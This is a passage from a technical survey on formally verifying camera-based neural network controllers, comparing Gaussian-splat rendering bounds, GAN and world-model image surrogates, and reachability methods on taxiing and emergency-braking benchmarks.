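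Li and colleagues compare every pair of splats instead of sorting them. Tᵢ becomes the product of (1 − aⱼIᵢⱼ) over all j, where Iᵢⱼ is 1 if splat j is in front of splat i and 0 otherwise. This gives the same colour as sorting when the camera's position is known. In the example, x cancels from the difference between the depths, so the difference is always 1. The order is therefore certain, and the brightness is exactly 0.9.

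Long, thin splats cause another problem. The renderer inverts a matrix that describes each splat's shape, and when a splat is very thin, a tiny change in this matrix causes a large change in its inverse. Li and colleagues bound the inverse with a series expansion. They also retrained one scene with a penalty on thin splats, which made the bounds much tighter.

They compared their method with CamVerif's interval images by converting two of its scenes to splats. The gap in the table is the distance between a pixel's lowest and highest colours, averaged over the image, and can be at most 1.73.

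| Scene | Camera range | Time, splats | Time, interval image | Gap, splats | Gap, interval image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pine trees | ±1 cm | 125 s | 222 s | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Pine trees | ±2 cm | 124 s | 251 s | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| London | ±1 cm | 105 s | 26 min | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| London | ±3 cm | 111 s | 29 min | 0.32 | 0.14 |

The new method was faster throughout, but its bounds loosened quickly as the range grew, so the abstract's claim that it preserves precision holds only for the smallest ranges. Bounds were much looser for a real garden, where moving the camera by up to 5 cm gave a computed gap of 1.10, while sampled images varied by only 0.08. Dividing the camera range into smaller parts tightens the bounds but takes more computation. For a 10 m range in the pine scene, doubling the number of parts from 100 to 200 reduced the gap from 0.47 to 0.41 and increased the time from 48 to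 82 minutes.

The NeurIPS version of *Abstract Rendering* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2025) added neural radiance fields, which are scenes stored as neural networks, and passed the image bounds to networks that classify objects, detect them or estimate the camera's position. In one experiment, Ji and colleagues divided the camera's circular path around an aeroplane into 62,832 small arcs. They proved that an image classifier recognises the aeroplane throughout 74.5 percent of the arcs, which took 19 hours. Sampling found only correct answers in 96.0 percent of the arcs, so the difference, 21.5 percent, is undecided. For a truck, the figures were 31.9 percent by proof and 71.8 percent by sampling.

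Position estimates had to have an error of at most 20 percent. Ji and colleagues proved that the estimates met this requirement for 23.3 percent of the camera range in one aeroplane scene and 70.0 percent in one truck scene.

These results cover a network's output for a single image, and they apply to a real camera only if the scene model matches reality. They don't establish a reach-avoid property, because no controller acts on the output to move a vehicle. Both versions leave control to future work. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* closes the loop, but only for simple simulated tasks. Closing the loop with splats would require bounds tight enough at every step for the network verifier to rule out some commands, and CamVerif's intervals were hardly that tight in the London scenes.

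## Can a learned image generator take the camera's place?

Engineers can train a neural network g to produce an image directly from the state, without first reconstructing a particular scene as a splat model requires. They train it on many recorded images, each paired with the state in which the camera took it. During verification, this network, called a perception surrogate, replaces the camera h in the closed loop, and a neural network verifier can analyse it together with the controller.

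### One network from state to steering angle

One state can produce many images, depending on the surroundings e, so most generators take a few extra numbers as input. These numbers are called latents, written z, and changing them changes the image without changing the state. One step of the loop becomes

s′ = f(s, u(g(s, z)))

The latents are usually random during training. In verification, each latent can take any value in an interval and can change at every step, and the proof has to hold for all of these choices.

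The combined network u(g(s, z)) maps a state s and latents z to a control action. For the taxiing aircraft, it has four inputs (p, θ and two latents), whereas the controller alone takes 128 pixels. The analysis covers only images that g can produce. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) points out that many safety requirements concern the state variables anyway.

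The graph is then built in the usual way. For example, a grid of 128 × 128 cells over positions up to 11 m off the centreline and headings up to 30° off has cells about 17 cm wide and 0.47° high. One cell covers positions from 2.06 to 2.23 m and headings from 0° to 0.47°. With perfect estimates, the steering angle in this cell would lie between −1.86° and −1.53°. Suppose the verifier, given this cell and the full range of both latents, can only show that the angle lies between −3° and −0.5°. After one second, the heading is then between about −3.0° and −0.03°, and the position between 1.94 and 2.25 m. This box touches three columns and seven rows of the grid, so 21 arrows leave the cell.

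### The taxiing benchmark

Katz and colleagues introduced this method with the taxiing aircraft, starting from 10,000 X-Plane images at the controller's resolution of 8 × 16 grey pixels. Later studies have used their system as a benchmark.

The generator is trained as part of a conditional generative adversarial network (GAN), which pairs it with a discriminator. The generator turns a state and random latents into an image. The discriminator receives either this image or a recorded one, together with the state, and estimates whether the image is real. As the discriminator gets better at spotting generated images, the generator has to produce more convincing ones. This procedure doesn't assign a meaning to any latent. In the taxiing images, the two latents together have to account for everything in e.

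Katz and colleagues first trained a generator with convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters across the whole picture. They then trained a simpler network, with four hidden layers of 256 units, to imitate the generator's output. This step, called distillation, reduced the generator from 2.76 million parameters to 232,000. The smaller generator and the perception network together form a network of eight ReLU layers that a verifier can handle.

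They checked both taxiing requirements, staying on the runway and moving towards its middle, over all 16,384 cells, with both latents ranging from −0.8 to 0.8. For the first requirement, they published a map with safe cells in grey and inconclusive cells in red, but did not report what percentage of cells were proved safe. Some starting states fail even with perfect estimates. For example, an aircraft 9.9 m off the centreline with its nose pointing 10° outward crosses the 10 m limit within a second. The map doesn't distinguish such states from those that were inconclusive only because the bounds were too loose.

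For the second requirement, they followed the reachable set from all positions up to 10 m off the centreline and all headings up to 10° off. The set shrank towards the centreline and stopped changing after 16 seconds, so this result covers taxiing of any duration.

*Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* repeated the computation. The original method narrowed the roughly 5,000 starting cells to 661, this time in 22 seconds. A more precise analysis of the same system, which combines two control steps in one query, narrowed them to 240. At least 421 of the 661 cells were therefore included only because of over-approximation, and the aircraft can't occupy them in the long run.

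*Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* builds on the same generator. According to Mitra and colleagues, it approximates the neural controller with linear pieces so that tools for continuous-time systems can compute the reachable states. This is another way to limit the error that accumulates from step to step.

### Faithful images and tractable proofs

An 8 × 16 pixel image of a runway is easy to generate. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* also introduced a benchmark in which a car must brake before it hits a stopped vehicle, with 32 × 32 images from the driving simulator CARLA. Each colour image has 24 times as many values as an image in the taxiing task. The GAN for the colour version has 3.86 million parameters and a self-attention layer, which lets each part of the image depend on every other part. When Akinwande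 and colleagues tried to verify the braking system with this generator, the problem did not fit in an Nvidia H100 processor's memory.

Widening the range of the latents covers more varied images but loosens the bounds on the action, which makes the proof harder. Because a GAN's latents have no physical meaning, engineers can't use a measurement to choose the range. In the braking benchmark, the published architecture draws four latents from a standard normal distribution, but the analysis restricts each of them to ±0.01. If the training used that distribution, a random draw would fall within the verified range about four times in a billion, so the proof may cover little more than one image per state.

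One response is to give up covering every latent value. *Learning Vision-Based Neural Network Controllers with Semi-Probabilistic Safety Guarantees* combines reachability analysis and a conditional generator with tail bounds, which limit the probability of rare outcomes for any underlying distribution. The guarantee is partly statistical, so the system is not "proved safe" in the sense used here. Other researchers have kept the worst-case proof and changed the generator.

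### Autoencoders

*Scalable and Interpretable Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles* (Parameshwaran and Wang, 2025) uses a variational autoencoder. Its encoder compresses an image into a few latents, and its decoder reconstructs the image from them. The training objective combines the reconstruction error with a penalty that keeps the latents close to a chosen distribution. Parameshwaran and Wang chose a mixture of bell curves so that different kinds of driving scene can form separate clusters.

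Their method has four steps:

1. Collect images and control actions from a driving simulator, and train the autoencoder on the images.
2. Encode each image and label the resulting latents with the action that belongs to it, such as steering left.
3. Enclose the latents that share a label in convex polytopes.
4. Join the decoder to the controller, and use α,β-CROWN to check that every point in a polytope leads to an action of the labelled kind.

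For a "left" polytope, the controller must steer left for every image decoded from it. To test robustness, Parameshwaran and Wang repeat the process with images they have brightened, darkened, rotated, shifted or blurred. The labels make the result easier to interpret than one for a range of unnamed latents, because each polytope corresponds to a recognisable driving situation.

The polytopes don't exactly match the set of real images. Because they are convex, they also contain the points between the encoded images, and some of these points may decode to images that no camera would record. A real image that differs from the training data may be encoded outside every polytope, where no proof applies.

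The method also doesn't verify the closed loop, which Parameshwaran and Wang name as the difference between their aim and that of Katz and colleagues. The method's latents describe the image, but no formula connects them to the vehicle's position and speed. Without such a formula, we can't work out which latents are possible after the next control action, so we can't determine the transitions between cells.

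The verdict "unsatisfied" means only that the verifier couldn't show that a requirement holds, so the requirement may still hold. Even a concrete latent value that leads to the wrong action would show only one bad decision, from which the vehicle might recover.

### One image per state

Geng and colleagues remove the latents, so their "deterministic world model" produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latents harm verification because their range has to be wide, which forces the verifier to cover far more images than the camera would produce.

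The model is a decoder with three ordinary layers followed by three transposed convolutions, which spread a small grid of numbers out into a larger one. The output is a grey image of 96 × 96 pixels. Two terms make up its training objective:

- **Weighted image error.** To find out which pixels matter, the method blanks out one small patch of a recorded image at a time and records how much the controller's action changes. Errors in influential pixels then count for more than errors in the background.
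- **Action error.** The controller receives both the recorded image and the generated one, and the model incurs a penalty for the squared difference between the two actions.

Adding the second term reduced the average action error from 0.248 to 0.018 in MountainCar, a simulated task in which an underpowered car has to climb a hill. The image error rose slightly.

Geng and colleagues compared the world model with a two-latent GAN. The table gives the GAN's figure first and the world model's second. The path error is the average difference between the states in the real loop and those in the surrogate loop, as a share of each variable's range. The last column concerns the margin by which a run meets the requirement. A verifier computes an interval that contains this margin for every run, and a narrower interval makes a proof more likely.

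| Task | Action error | Path error | Width of margin interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 0.064 / 0.014 | 5.5% / 0.8% | 0.963 / 0.014 |
| MountainCar | 0.311 / 0.018 | 3.5% / 0.07% | 0.322 / 0.173 |
| Pendulum | 0.020 / 0.013 | 0.13% / 0.08% | 1.533 / 0.793 |
| Braking in CARLA | 0.123 / 0.025 | 5.3% / 4.5% | 1.832 / 0.477 |

Three of these tasks favour a model without latents, because CartPole, MountainCar and Pendulum are simple drawings that look the same whenever the state is the same. Any variation a GAN adds is an error. The braking scene is closer to a real camera's view, and there the world model's path error was only slightly lower than the GAN's. The interval is also narrower partly because the proof covers less, since a model with one image per state leaves out any changes that light or weather make to the real image.

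Training on the controller's actions also has a drawback. When Geng and colleagues gave the action term 1,000 times its usual weight, the action error barely changed but the images became much worse. They describe the resulting model as fitting the given controller rather than the camera. Even at the usual weight, a surrogate tuned to one controller may be less accurate for another.

### Latents with a physical meaning

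Akinwande and colleagues keep the latents but tie them to measurable quantities, and call the result a stochastic world model. In their model for the colour braking task, the single latent is the sun's altitude, from 0° to 90°. A proof that covers the whole latent range therefore covers every altitude of the sun, so a reader can tell which conditions the proof includes.

Known latents also make a discriminator unnecessary. The simulator supplies the state and the sun's altitude for every frame, so the model can learn by comparing its output directly with the recorded image. A GAN needs a discriminator because its training data does not record which latent belongs to which image, which leaves no single correct output to compare with. Akinwande and colleagues recorded 13,056 frames in 240 drives through one CARLA town, with the sun fixed during each drive. The training objective is the average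 pixel error plus a term for structural similarity. The model has 28,591 parameters and took about 30 seconds to train.

The image takes shape in stages:

1. A linear layer turns the state into 32 small feature maps of 4 × 4 numbers each. A feature map, or channel, is a grid that records where some visual pattern occurs.
2. Three transposed convolutions double the resolution each time, to 32 × 32, with batch normalisation and a ReLU after each.
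3. The latent adjusts the final feature maps, a convolution combines them into a colour image, and the latent adjusts that image once more.
4. The function tanh squeezes every colour value into the range from −1 to 1.

The adjustment in stage 3 is called feature-wise linear modulation, or FiLM. It replaces each value h in a channel with

(1 + γ(z)) h + β(z)

where γ and β are linear functions of z plus a constant. If a low sun makes γ equal to −0.4 and β equal to 0, every value in that channel falls by 40 percent. Training starts with γ and β at zero, so the latent initially has no effect. Because the same factor applies to a whole channel, the state determines where things are in the picture and the latent mainly determines how they look. This probably makes some effects of light hard to reproduce, such as a shadow that lengthens as the sun sinks.

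Most of these operations suit a verifier that carries linear upper and lower bounds through a network. Linear layers and convolutions preserve such bounds, and the verifier can enclose a ReLU or tanh between two straight lines. After training, batch normalisation scales and shifts each channel by constants, so it is linear too. Layer normalisation, the common alternative, divides by a standard deviation computed from the current input. If the verifier can only bound this deviation between 0.1 and 1, dividing by it can multiply a value by anything from 1 to 10.

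The exception is the product of γ(z) and h, since both vary. For this, Akinwande and colleagues use a standard method called the McCormick relaxation. For example, let γ lie in [0, 0.5] and h in [1, 2]. Since γ and h − 1 are never negative, neither is their product, which gives γh ≥ γ. The same argument for the other ends of the ranges gives

max(γ, 2γ + 0.5h − 1) ≤ γh ≤ min(2γ, γ + 0.5h − 0.5)

Every expression in the bounds is linear. At γ = 0.25 and h = 1.5, the true product γh is 0.375, and the bounds give a range from 0.25 to 0.5. Smaller cells and narrower latent ranges tighten the bounds.

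The proof lets the latent change independently at every step, so the sun may jump from the horizon to the zenith within 0.05 seconds. This covers all real conditions with a steady sun, but also runs that can't occur, and the system could fail in some of them. Weather, other roads and other vehicles are outside the latent range. The evidence for using a physical latent so far comes from one quantity in one simulated town, because the taxiing model and the grey braking model have no such latent.

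Mitra and colleagues describe another way to give the variation some structure, which is to start with a model of perfect perception and add noise learned from real data. A generative model generates ordinary noise such as blur, while a classifier predicts which parts of an observation have larger disturbances, such as reflected LiDAR beams.

### Measuring fidelity

Akinwande and colleagues used two measures to compare the generators on frames held out from the world models' training. One was root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference per pixel, with pixel values running from 0 (black) to 1 (white). A lower RMSE is better.

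The structural similarity index (SSIM) compares small windows, here 7 × 7 pixels, and averages the results. For windows x and y with means μ, variances σ² and covariance σ_xy, it is

SSIM = [(2μ_xμ_y + C₁)(2σ_xy + C₂)] / [(μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)(σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

The constants C₁ = 0.0001 and C₂ = 0.0009 prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. Suppose about half of the pixels in a window have brightness 0.4 and the rest 0.6. A copy that is 0.1 brighter everywhere has an RMSE of 0.1 and an SSIM of about 0.98. A uniform grey window of brightness 0.5 also has an RMSE of 0.1, but its SSIM is only about 0.08 because it lacks the pattern.

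| Task | Generator | Parameters | RMSE | SSIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taxiing | Convolutional GAN | 2.76 million | 0.041 | 0.855 |
| Taxiing | Distilled GAN | 232,000 | 0.041 | 0.849 |
| Taxiing | World model | 50,000 | 0.037 | 0.867 |
| Taxiing | World model | 231,000 | 0.032 | 0.904 |
| Braking, grey | GAN | 430,000 | 0.186 | 0.449 |
| Braking, grey | World model | 30,000 | 0.167 | 0.713 |
| Braking, colour | GAN with self-attention | 3.86 million | 0.191 | 0.489 |
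| Braking, colour | World model | 29,000 | 0.118 | 0.823 |

On the taxiing task, distillation reduced the GAN's fidelity very little, and a world model of the same size as the distilled GAN had a 21 percent lower RMSE. If anything, this comparison favored the distilled GAN, whose training had included the held-out frames.

The gap on the colour braking images, between 0.489 and 0.823, is harder to interpret because three differences between the models probably account for part of it. The world model received the sun's altitude for each frame, while the GAN's latents stayed at the centre of their range. The test frames came from the same collection of drives as the world model's training data, whereas the GAN's training data is unpublished and may have looked different. The world model's training objective also includes SSIM. Still, the results show that a more faithful generator need not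 be larger, since the best model for this task has less than a hundredth of the GAN's parameters.

### What a proof with a surrogate establishes

Here, "proved safe" means that every run of the loop with g in it meets the requirement, for all starting states in the cell and all latents in the chosen range. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* gives the example of a car 5 m ahead. Nobody can formally specify all real images of such a car, but "all images that this GAN produces for 5 m" is a precise set. The paper acknowledges that safety with the GAN does not guarantee safety in the real world.

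The proof would carry over to the real camera if, for every state s and every admissible e, some latent z in the range satisfied

u(g(s, z)) = u(h(s, e))

Every real run would then also be a run of the surrogate loop. The generated images wouldn't have to match the camera's exactly, as long as the controller responded in the same way. The proof could miss a failure if the generator left out some images, but extra images would only make the proof harder.

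For this reason, Katz and colleagues report a recall metric, which measures how much of the range of plausible images their generator captures. The RMSE and SSIM figures, by contrast, compare each frame with one generated image and don't test whether another latent value would have produced a closer match.

A low average error can also hide an error that matters. In a 128-pixel taxiing image, one pixel that is wrong by 0.4 gives an RMSE of 0.035, within the range of the scores above, and that pixel could belong to the centreline. Even the best taxiing surrogate has a larger average error than the 0.028 per pixel that Julian and colleagues' search program needed to drive the aircraft off the runway. Unlike the search program's changes, the generator's errors aren't chosen to cause failure, but a fidelity score of this size can't rule failure out.

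Akinwande and colleagues state that no formal guarantee relates their surrogate to the camera it replaces. Their equations include a disturbance term that could account for the generator's error if there were a known bound on how much that error can change the control action, but the term is zero in both of their tasks.

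## How are undecided cells settled?

Settling an undecided cell requires either a tighter proof or a failing run. Two research groups have tried to settle the same 10,000 cells of the emergency-braking benchmark, using the same image generator. Their results show how much a better verifier helps when the vehicle and its controller stay the same.

### The benchmark

The braking car's state has two variables, its distance d from the stopped vehicle it must not hit and its speed v. Feiyang Cai, Chuchu Fan and Stanley Bak set up the benchmark in *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, with d ranging from 0 to 60 m and v from 0 to 30 m/s. They divided each range into 100 equal parts, so each cell measures 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s.

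The generator turns the distance into a grey image. A perception network estimates the distance from this image, and a controller turns the estimate and the true speed into a braking command u between 0 and 1. With 20 control steps per second, the state changes as follows:

d′ = d − 0.05 v

v′ = v − 0.05 (2.53 + 5.40 u)

Even when u is 0, the car decelerates at 2.53 m/s², so it always stops within 11.9 seconds. A proof over that period therefore covers every run to its end. Full braking decelerates the car at 7.93 m/s², which stops it from 30 m/s in about 57 m. In roughly a third of the grid, even full braking from the start comes too late, so any correct verifier must leave thousands of cells unproved, however good the controller is.

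### How boxes lose information

Suppose several cars start between 12 and 16 m from an obstacle, all moving at 8 m/s. After one second, each car has covered 8 m, so the cars are between 4 and 8 m from the obstacle. The controller then changes the speed of a car that started D m away to D − 10 m/s, which gives speeds between 2 and 6 m/s, with nearer cars going slower. In the next second, each car covers D − 10 m of its remaining D − 8 m and ends up exactly 2 m from the obstacle.

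A verifier that stores only the two ranges computes a smallest distance of 4 − 6 = −2 m, which means a collision. This collision would require a car that is 4 m away and moving at 6 m/s, but the car at 4 m moves at 2 m/s and the car moving at 6 m/s is 8 m away.

Cai and colleagues distinguish two places where a verifier loses such connections. One-step error arises within a control step, when the verifier bounds the action over a whole cell and then combines every action in that range with every state in the cell. Multi-step error arises between control steps, when the verifier enlarges its result to whole grid cells before continuing.

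At 20 steps per second, multi-step error is severe. A car in the farthest column of the grid moving at 0.3 m/s or less stops within three steps and covers at most 1.5 cm, a fortieth of a cell, in each. But if it starts close enough to the edge of its cell, one step takes it into the next column. The graph does not record that the car has only just crossed the edge or that it has slowed down, so a path can continue at almost 0.3 m/s from the edge of the new cell nearest the obstacle, cross into the next column, and repeat this until it reaches the obstacle almost 60 m away.

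### One network for several steps

Cai and colleagues reduce one-step error by composition, treating the dynamics as further layers of the network after the generator, the perception network and the controller. The combined network takes in the current state and latents and returns the next state, so the verifier bounds the next state directly instead of bounding the action first. In the example above, the final distance becomes (D − 8) − (D − 10) = 2.

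To reduce multi-step error, the method unrolls the loop by placing several copies of this network in a row. A single query then bounds the state two or three steps later, without enlarging the intermediate sets of states to whole grid cells. Each copy has its own latents. The method must also compute the states after each smaller number of steps, since it could otherwise miss a crash between two checks.

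The braking car has linear dynamics, which fit easily into a last layer. The taxiing aircraft was harder because its heading depends on the tangent of the steering angle. The first rough bounds on that angle extended past 90°, where the tangent is unbounded, so the verifier α,β-CROWN returned infinite bounds. Cai and colleagues switched to nnenum, which analyses ReLU networks exactly and returns star sets, flat-sided shapes that record which input leads to which output. They then replaced the sine and tangent with straight-line approximations plus a bound on the error.

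The table compares the taxiing results. The middle columns give the number of cells the aircraft may occupy, first after two steps from a single cell, and then once the reachable set from all starting states has stopped changing.

| Method | After two steps | Final set | Computing time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Katz and colleagues' method | 55 | 661 | not reported |
| Composition, one step | 40 | 383 | 51 hours |
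| Composition, two steps | 25 | 240 | 3,955 hours |

The earlier method's final set is 175 percent larger than the one from two-step unrolling. All three methods showed that the aircraft converges towards the centreline, so the extra precision did not change the conclusion on this task, but it did in two variants. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only the two-step method could prove that the aircraft stays on the runway. With a less-trained controller, both new methods succeeded and the earlier one failed.

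On the braking benchmark the effect was much larger:

| Steps per query | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 384 |
| 3 | 2,669 |

Cai and colleagues also ran 5,000 simulations from random points in each cell and found collisions in 3,463 cells, which left 3,868 undecided. They did not unroll further because the combined network becomes too large to analyse in a reasonable time.

Enlargement to whole cells still causes much of the imprecision at three steps per query. At full braking, three steps reduce the car's speed by 1.19 m/s, slightly less than four cells. A path in the graph may therefore drop by only three cells, or 0.9 m/s. Starting from 15 m/s, such a path needs about 17 queries to stop, and the enlargement can place the car up to 0.6 m too close to the obstacle at each query. The enlargement alone can therefore take up about 10 m of the distance to the obstacle, while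 the real car needs about 15 m to stop.

A slower controller makes fewer decisions per run and so gives these errors fewer chances to build up. Cai and colleagues repeated the analysis with 10 and 5 control steps per second:

| Control steps per second | Shown unsafe | Proved safe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 3,463 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| 10 | 3,521 | 5,739 | 740 |
| 5 | 3,617 | 6,035 | 348 |

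The car that reacts more slowly crashes from slightly more cells, yet the verifier proves more than twice as many of its cells safe. Most of the undecided cells at 20 steps per second therefore seem to be undecided because of the method. This is only an indication, because a proof for a controller that acts 10 times per second does not apply to one that acts 20 times. The paper's appendix swaps the labels for 5 and 20 steps.

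### Splitting by effect on the control action

Smaller cells also tighten the bounds, but halving every side of a four-dimensional cell produces 16 pieces to analyse. Cutting one side at a time takes less computation, provided the verifier chooses the right side. The obvious rule is to cut the widest side.

Geng and colleagues tested other rules on several tasks, including a braking task set up differently from the 10,000-cell benchmark. The car starts at 6 to 6.4 m/s, 6 to 8 m from a stopped vehicle, and must stop no more than 3.5 m from it without colliding. Two more variables, brake strength and the deceleration without braking, represent brake wear and road friction and stay constant during a run. The method starts with one box containing all starting states and repeatedly cuts it into smaller boxes.

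A box can remain undecided because it is mixed, meaning that some of its states meet the requirement and others don't, or because the bounds are too loose. To tell the difference, Geng and colleagues simulate 1,000 runs and fit a statistical model that predicts by what margin a run from any given state meets the requirement. If the predicted margin changes sign within a box, they treat the box as mixed and cut the side along which the margin varies most. They treat every other undecided box as loose and apply what they call action-guided splitting:

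1. Cut the box in half along one variable.
2. Simulate one run from the centre of each half.
3. Add up the differences between the two runs' control actions over all time steps.
4. Repeat this for every variable, and keep the cut with the largest total.

Suppose a cut along distance gives two runs whose braking commands differ by 0.1 at each of 20 steps, for a total of 2, while a cut along speed gives commands that differ by only 0.01 per step, for a total of 0.2. The method cuts along distance, even if the box is wider in speed. The simulations only guide the cuts, and every proof comes from guaranteed bounds, so a misleading simulation can waste time but cannot produce a false proof.

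The table shows how much of the starting box remained undecided after 800 seconds for braking and for a four-variable version of CartPole, a pole-balancing task.

| Which side to cut | CartPole | Braking |
|---|---|---|
| All sides at once | 21.9% | 80.6% |
| The widest side | 17.9% | 76.4% |
| The side along which the predicted margin varies most | 63.4% | 61.0% |
| The side with most effect on the current action | 86.1% | 83.3% |
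| Action-guided splitting | 8.2% | 55.6% |

The fourth rule did badly because some variables do not appear in the current image. A single image of the cart does not show its speed, so speed has no effect on the current action, and the rule never cuts along it. But speed determines where the cart will be in later images, which changes later actions. Action-guided splitting captures this effect because it compares whole runs. On the braking task, it made 53 percent of its cuts along the two variables that do not appear in the image.

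Action-guided splitting lost its advantage on a pendulum task with only two state variables, where it left 4.31 percent undecided, compared with 4.29 percent for the rule based on the predicted margin. Which side to split would probably matter little on the 10,000-cell benchmark, which also has two variables. Even the best rule left more than half of the four-variable braking box undecided, so it does not solve the problem of extra dimensions.

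A verifier can also choose when during a run to cut the reachable set. Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Closing the Loop*, cut it partway through as well as at the start. Every run passes through one of the resulting pieces, so proofs for all the pieces cover every run. They compared this with cutting only at the start, on two systems without a camera and with each method limited to 96 pieces. Cutting partway as well made the final sets 1.4 and 1.7 times smaller and took 15 to 25 percent more computing time.

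### Working from both ends

For the 10,000-cell benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues combined several of these ideas with a search for failures and an analysis that runs backwards. The procedure has five parts:

1. **Sampling.** It simulates 5,000 runs from each cell, then searches more closely in up to five rounds of 4,000 runs. (Search methods for finding failures are a subject of their own.)
2. **Forward bounds.** It computes bounds on distance and speed step by step until the car has certainly stopped. If the lower bound on distance is still positive at that point, the cell is safe. If that bound reaches zero first, this analysis has failed and the cell remains undecided.
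3. **Tighter bounds and smaller cells.** The straight lines that enclose each ReLU have adjustable slopes. For inputs between −2 and 5, for example, any line through the origin with a slope from 0 to 1 stays below the ReLU. The procedure adjusts these slopes to get the tightest final bound. It also cuts a cell into 4, 16 or 36 pieces, and three stubborn cells into 144. The whole cell counts as safe only if every piece is.
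4. **Symbolic analysis.** It expresses later states as linear bounds in terms of the starting state. Like unrolling, this preserves connections between steps.
5. **Backward analysis.** It starts from the collision and works out which earlier states could have led to it.

The cars from the earlier example show why backward analysis helps. The forward boxes allow distances from 4 to 8 m and speeds from 2 to 6 m/s. A collision in the next second requires the speed in m/s to be at least as great as the distance in m. The distance must therefore be at most 6 m, because no speed exceeds 6 m/s, and the speed must be at least 4 m/s, because no distance is below 4 m.

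The distance after the first second is D − 8, so a distance of at most 6 m requires D to be at most 14. The speed is D − 10, so a speed of at least 4 m/s requires D to be at least 14. Only the car that started at exactly 14 m could crash. A second forward calculation for this car gives a distance of 6 m and a speed of 4 m/s after the first second, and the car ends 2 m from the obstacle, so all the cars are safe. Each calculation used only separate ranges for distance and speed, but the backward pass narrowed the starting range until those ranges were precise enough.

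### The greyscale result

Akinwande and colleagues settled every cell of the benchmark with grey images:

| Verifier | Proved safe | Shown unsafe | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | 2,669 | 3,463 | 3,868 |
| Akinwande and colleagues | 6,536 | 3,464 | 0 |

Of the 3,868 undecided cells, 3,867 turned out to be safe with this generator in place of the camera, and one contained a collision. Counting them all as unsafe would have raised the unsafe share of the grid from 35 percent to 73 percent. The proofs assume that rounding errors in the software did not affect any bound, which Akinwande and colleagues checked but do not guarantee.

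This proportion need not hold for other systems. Cai and colleagues ran 5,000 simulations in each cell before counting it as undecided. If one starting state in a thousand leads to a collision, 5,000 random starts have a more than 99 percent chance of including one. If one in a million does, the chance is about 0.5 percent. Failures that rare are more likely in systems with more state variables or more varied surroundings. In this system, the latents cover such a narrow range that each distance produces almost the same image every time.

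The braking task also has a simple geometry. A car that starts nearer or faster is generally in more danger, so the unsafe states probably form a single region with one border. A drone flying between trees could have many small unsafe regions, some inside cells where every sampled run was safe. Finally, the earlier verifier's bounds were especially loose at 20 control steps per second. A more precise verifier leaves fewer safe cells undecided, so cells with real failures can make up a larger share of those that remain.

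Backward analysis settled more safe cells than all the other parts together:

| Part of the procedure | Grey images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling (shown unsafe) | 3,464 | 3,498 |
| Forward bounds | 2,208 | 305 |
| Tighter bounds and smaller cells | 551 | 156 |
| Symbolic analysis | 3 | 0 |
| Backward analysis | 3,774 | 4,216 |
| Undecided | 0 | 1,825 |

The table lists each cell under the analysis that settled it, so it doesn't show how many cells each analysis could have settled alone. The small contribution of symbolic analysis is still surprising, given how much unrolling helped Cai and colleagues. Akinwande and colleagues say they have not yet found the reason.

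### What the last cells cost

The greyscale benchmark took 1,043 GPU-hours (hours of computing on one graphics processor). About 1,030 of these went to the cells that the earlier method had left undecided, an average of 16 minutes per cell. The 2,669 cells that Cai and colleagues had already proved safe took less than 10 hours. Akinwande and colleagues settled more than 80 percent of the grid in the first 160 hours and needed about 880 more for the rest.

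Cai and colleagues compare their total with 374 GPU-hours for the earlier method. This comparison is weak evidence of which method is more efficient, because they added up times from several machines with different processors. They also link the 374 hours to the controller with 10 steps per second, while the benchmark uses 20. The figure for the easy cells suggests that the newer procedure is fast where the earlier one succeeded, but faster hardware could account for part of that speed.

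### Colour images and attention

For the colour version, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the GAN with their stochastic world model, whose single latent is the sun's altitude. In 550 GPU-hours, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found collisions in 3,498. They had not yet analysed 1,822 of the 1,825 undecided cells. If compute time rises as it did for grey images, they estimate that the full grid will take about 3,600 GPU-hours.

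Nearly all of the undecided greyscale cells were safe, but the same may not be true of those in the colour version. The sun's altitude can vary in that version, so a cell can contain failures that depend on a particular sequence of lighting conditions, and random sampling is less likely to find them.

Akinwande and colleagues also replaced the published colour benchmark's perception network, which uses attention, with a convolutional network that is easier to analyse. To relate two parts of an image, an attention layer multiplies numbers computed from both, turns the results into weights using exponentials and a division, and then multiplies again. When the input is a set of images, all these numbers vary at once, and each operation loosens the bounds. According to Akinwande and colleagues, nobody has yet found an efficient way to bound attention.

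To measure the difference, they gave three perception networks 10 GPU-hours each on the same block of 100 undecided cells, and let any network that finished the block continue with other cells:

| Perception network | Parameters | Cells proved safe | Average distance error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 120 | 0.384 m |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 55 | 0.383 m |
| Published size, with attention | 1.73 million | 10 | 0.166 m |

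The two small networks are almost the same size and equally accurate, so attention seems to account for most of the difference between 120 and 55 cells. The large network estimates distance more than twice as accurately, but each proof takes about an hour, compared with five minutes for the convolutional network.

Verification is still possible when the networks use attention. Cai and colleagues analysed a colour version, with 10 control steps per second, in which both the generator and the perception network use attention. They proved 5,707 cells safe, found collisions in 3,517 and left 776 undecided. They report that this took about 3,600 GPU-hours, nearly ten times as many as the convolutional version with grey images.

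## Can a description of perception errors replace the camera and the network?

Most of the computing time on the braking benchmark went into bounding what the image generator and the perception network do with whole sets of inputs. If the controller acts only on an estimate of the state, a verifier can leave out both networks. It then needs only a description of which estimates may come back when the vehicle is in state s. One step of the loop becomes

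s′ = f(s, π(ŝ)), with ŝ in M(s)

where ŝ is the estimated state, π is the controller without the perception network, and M(s) is the set of permitted estimates. For the taxiing aircraft, π is the one-line steering law, so the verification problem has a handful of variables and no pixels. The perception network can be of any size or type, because nobody has to analyse it. The difficulty moves elsewhere: somebody has to show that the real camera and network keep to M.

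### Perception contracts

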